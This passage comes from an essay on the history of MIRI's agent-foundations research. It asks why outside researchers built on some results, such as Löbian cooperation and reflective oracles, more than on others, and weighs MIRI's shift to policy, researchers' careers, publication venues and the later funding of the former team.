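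The policy may have affected tiling agents more than the others. Soares wrote in 2018 that he had "stumbled across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem" during his newer research. He said a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually". This would discourage anyone thinking of working on the problem, since they might spend years on something MIRI had already solved. But Weaver's reply was the only clear outside extension in the five years before the announcement, so tiling was already attracting few outsiders.

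### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI (2024) dates the start of its retreat from alignment research to late 2020 and 2021. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Malo, 2024) quotes Soares's December 2020 verdict that the 2017 research push had "largely failed". That push was the newer, mostly private program, which relied on building software, so the verdict wasn't directly about the five results. In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

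The agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. In a discussion of the newsletter announcing this, someone speaking for MIRI said its leaders no longer had enough hope in agent foundations to support it themselves, though he was glad it existed.

This may have discouraged outsiders too, since newcomers may reasonably decide against working in a field that its founding organization has given up on. But the Google paper on reflective oracles came out in 2025 and the ETH Zürich paper on Löbian cooperation in 2026, both after the team had left. Neither group depended on MIRI for its interest in the subject.

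### Careers

Researchers' careers are a more promising explanation, because they differ from one result to another. Critch moved from MIRI to the University of California, Berkeley, where Stuart Russell is a professor, and kept working on programs that cooperate by proof. He and Russell helped write the 2022 list of problems that Duclaux and colleagues later took up. If Critch had left the subject in 2016, outsiders would have had only the broader questions from 2014.

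But Critch also co-wrote *Logical Induction*. He took his knowledge of both results to Berkeley, and only Löbian cooperation led to a list of small, precise problems, so a university post can't explain the difference. Perhaps he liked Löbian cooperation more, or perhaps it was easier to divide into small questions.

Leike's career mattered most for reflective oracles, though he hadn't invented them. He wrote his doctorate under Hutter, and his thesis gave the full proofs about several players learning together. Unlike most workshop visitors, a doctoral student has several years and a strong reason to finish such proofs. Leike later went into industry, but Hutter kept working on AIXI and co-wrote the papers with Wyeth and with the Google team.

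This supports the career explanation, but Hutter took up reflective oracles because his field already had a use for them. A field can adopt a theorem only through particular people, so the two explanations overlap.

The career explanation fits Taylor and Christiano poorly. Taylor was an author of the papers on reflective oracles, logical induction and quantilization, and outsiders treated the three results very differently. Christiano co-wrote the papers on Löbian cooperation and reflective oracles, then turned to training language models from human feedback. Outsiders still built more directly on those two results than on any others.

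Logical induction fits the career explanation better. Garrabrant and Demski stayed at MIRI until 2024, and a nonprofit has no doctoral students who need thesis topics. The theory of boundedly rational agents came about because Demski worked with Oesterheld and Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon University. More collaborations like this might have led to more work that built on logical induction.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's work also shows the limits of such contacts. They worked at a university, had a conference audience and knew MIRI's work well, but they chose an auction over a market, and simulation over Löb's theorem, because those choices suited their own questions.

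Publication in a journal or at a conference is an even poorer guide to whether outsiders extended a result. Logical induction had a conference paper and quantilization began with a workshop paper, but outsiders extended quantilization sooner. Only the work on tiling agents, which never had a journal version, clearly fits the idea that poor publication holds a result back.

Careers therefore explain the timing and authorship of the extensions better than they explain which results outsiders could extend. Without Critch and Hutter, the work on Löbian cooperation and reflective oracles would probably have come later or not at all. But similar help led to less outside work on logical induction, and the first outside researchers to use quantilization did so without such help.

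### Who can afford to do this work now

When MIRI stopped supporting the team, its members had to find their own money. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote that he had spent much of his research time that year discussing the team's future and then applying for grants and jobs. He had no grant yet, so he asked readers for monthly donations. A network called AFFINE applied for funding for several former members but received only a small amount.

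Some of them work at the same organization again. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced a group that includes Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. They plan to hire experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later.

This support is most likely to help logical induction and tiling, the subjects that Garrabrant and Demski know best. At first it will mostly produce work by insiders or mixed teams. It could lead to outside extensions later if junior researchers take these problems to universities and interest their colleagues in them. Löbian cooperation and reflective oracles depend less on the new group, because researchers in Zürich and at Google already work on them with their own support.
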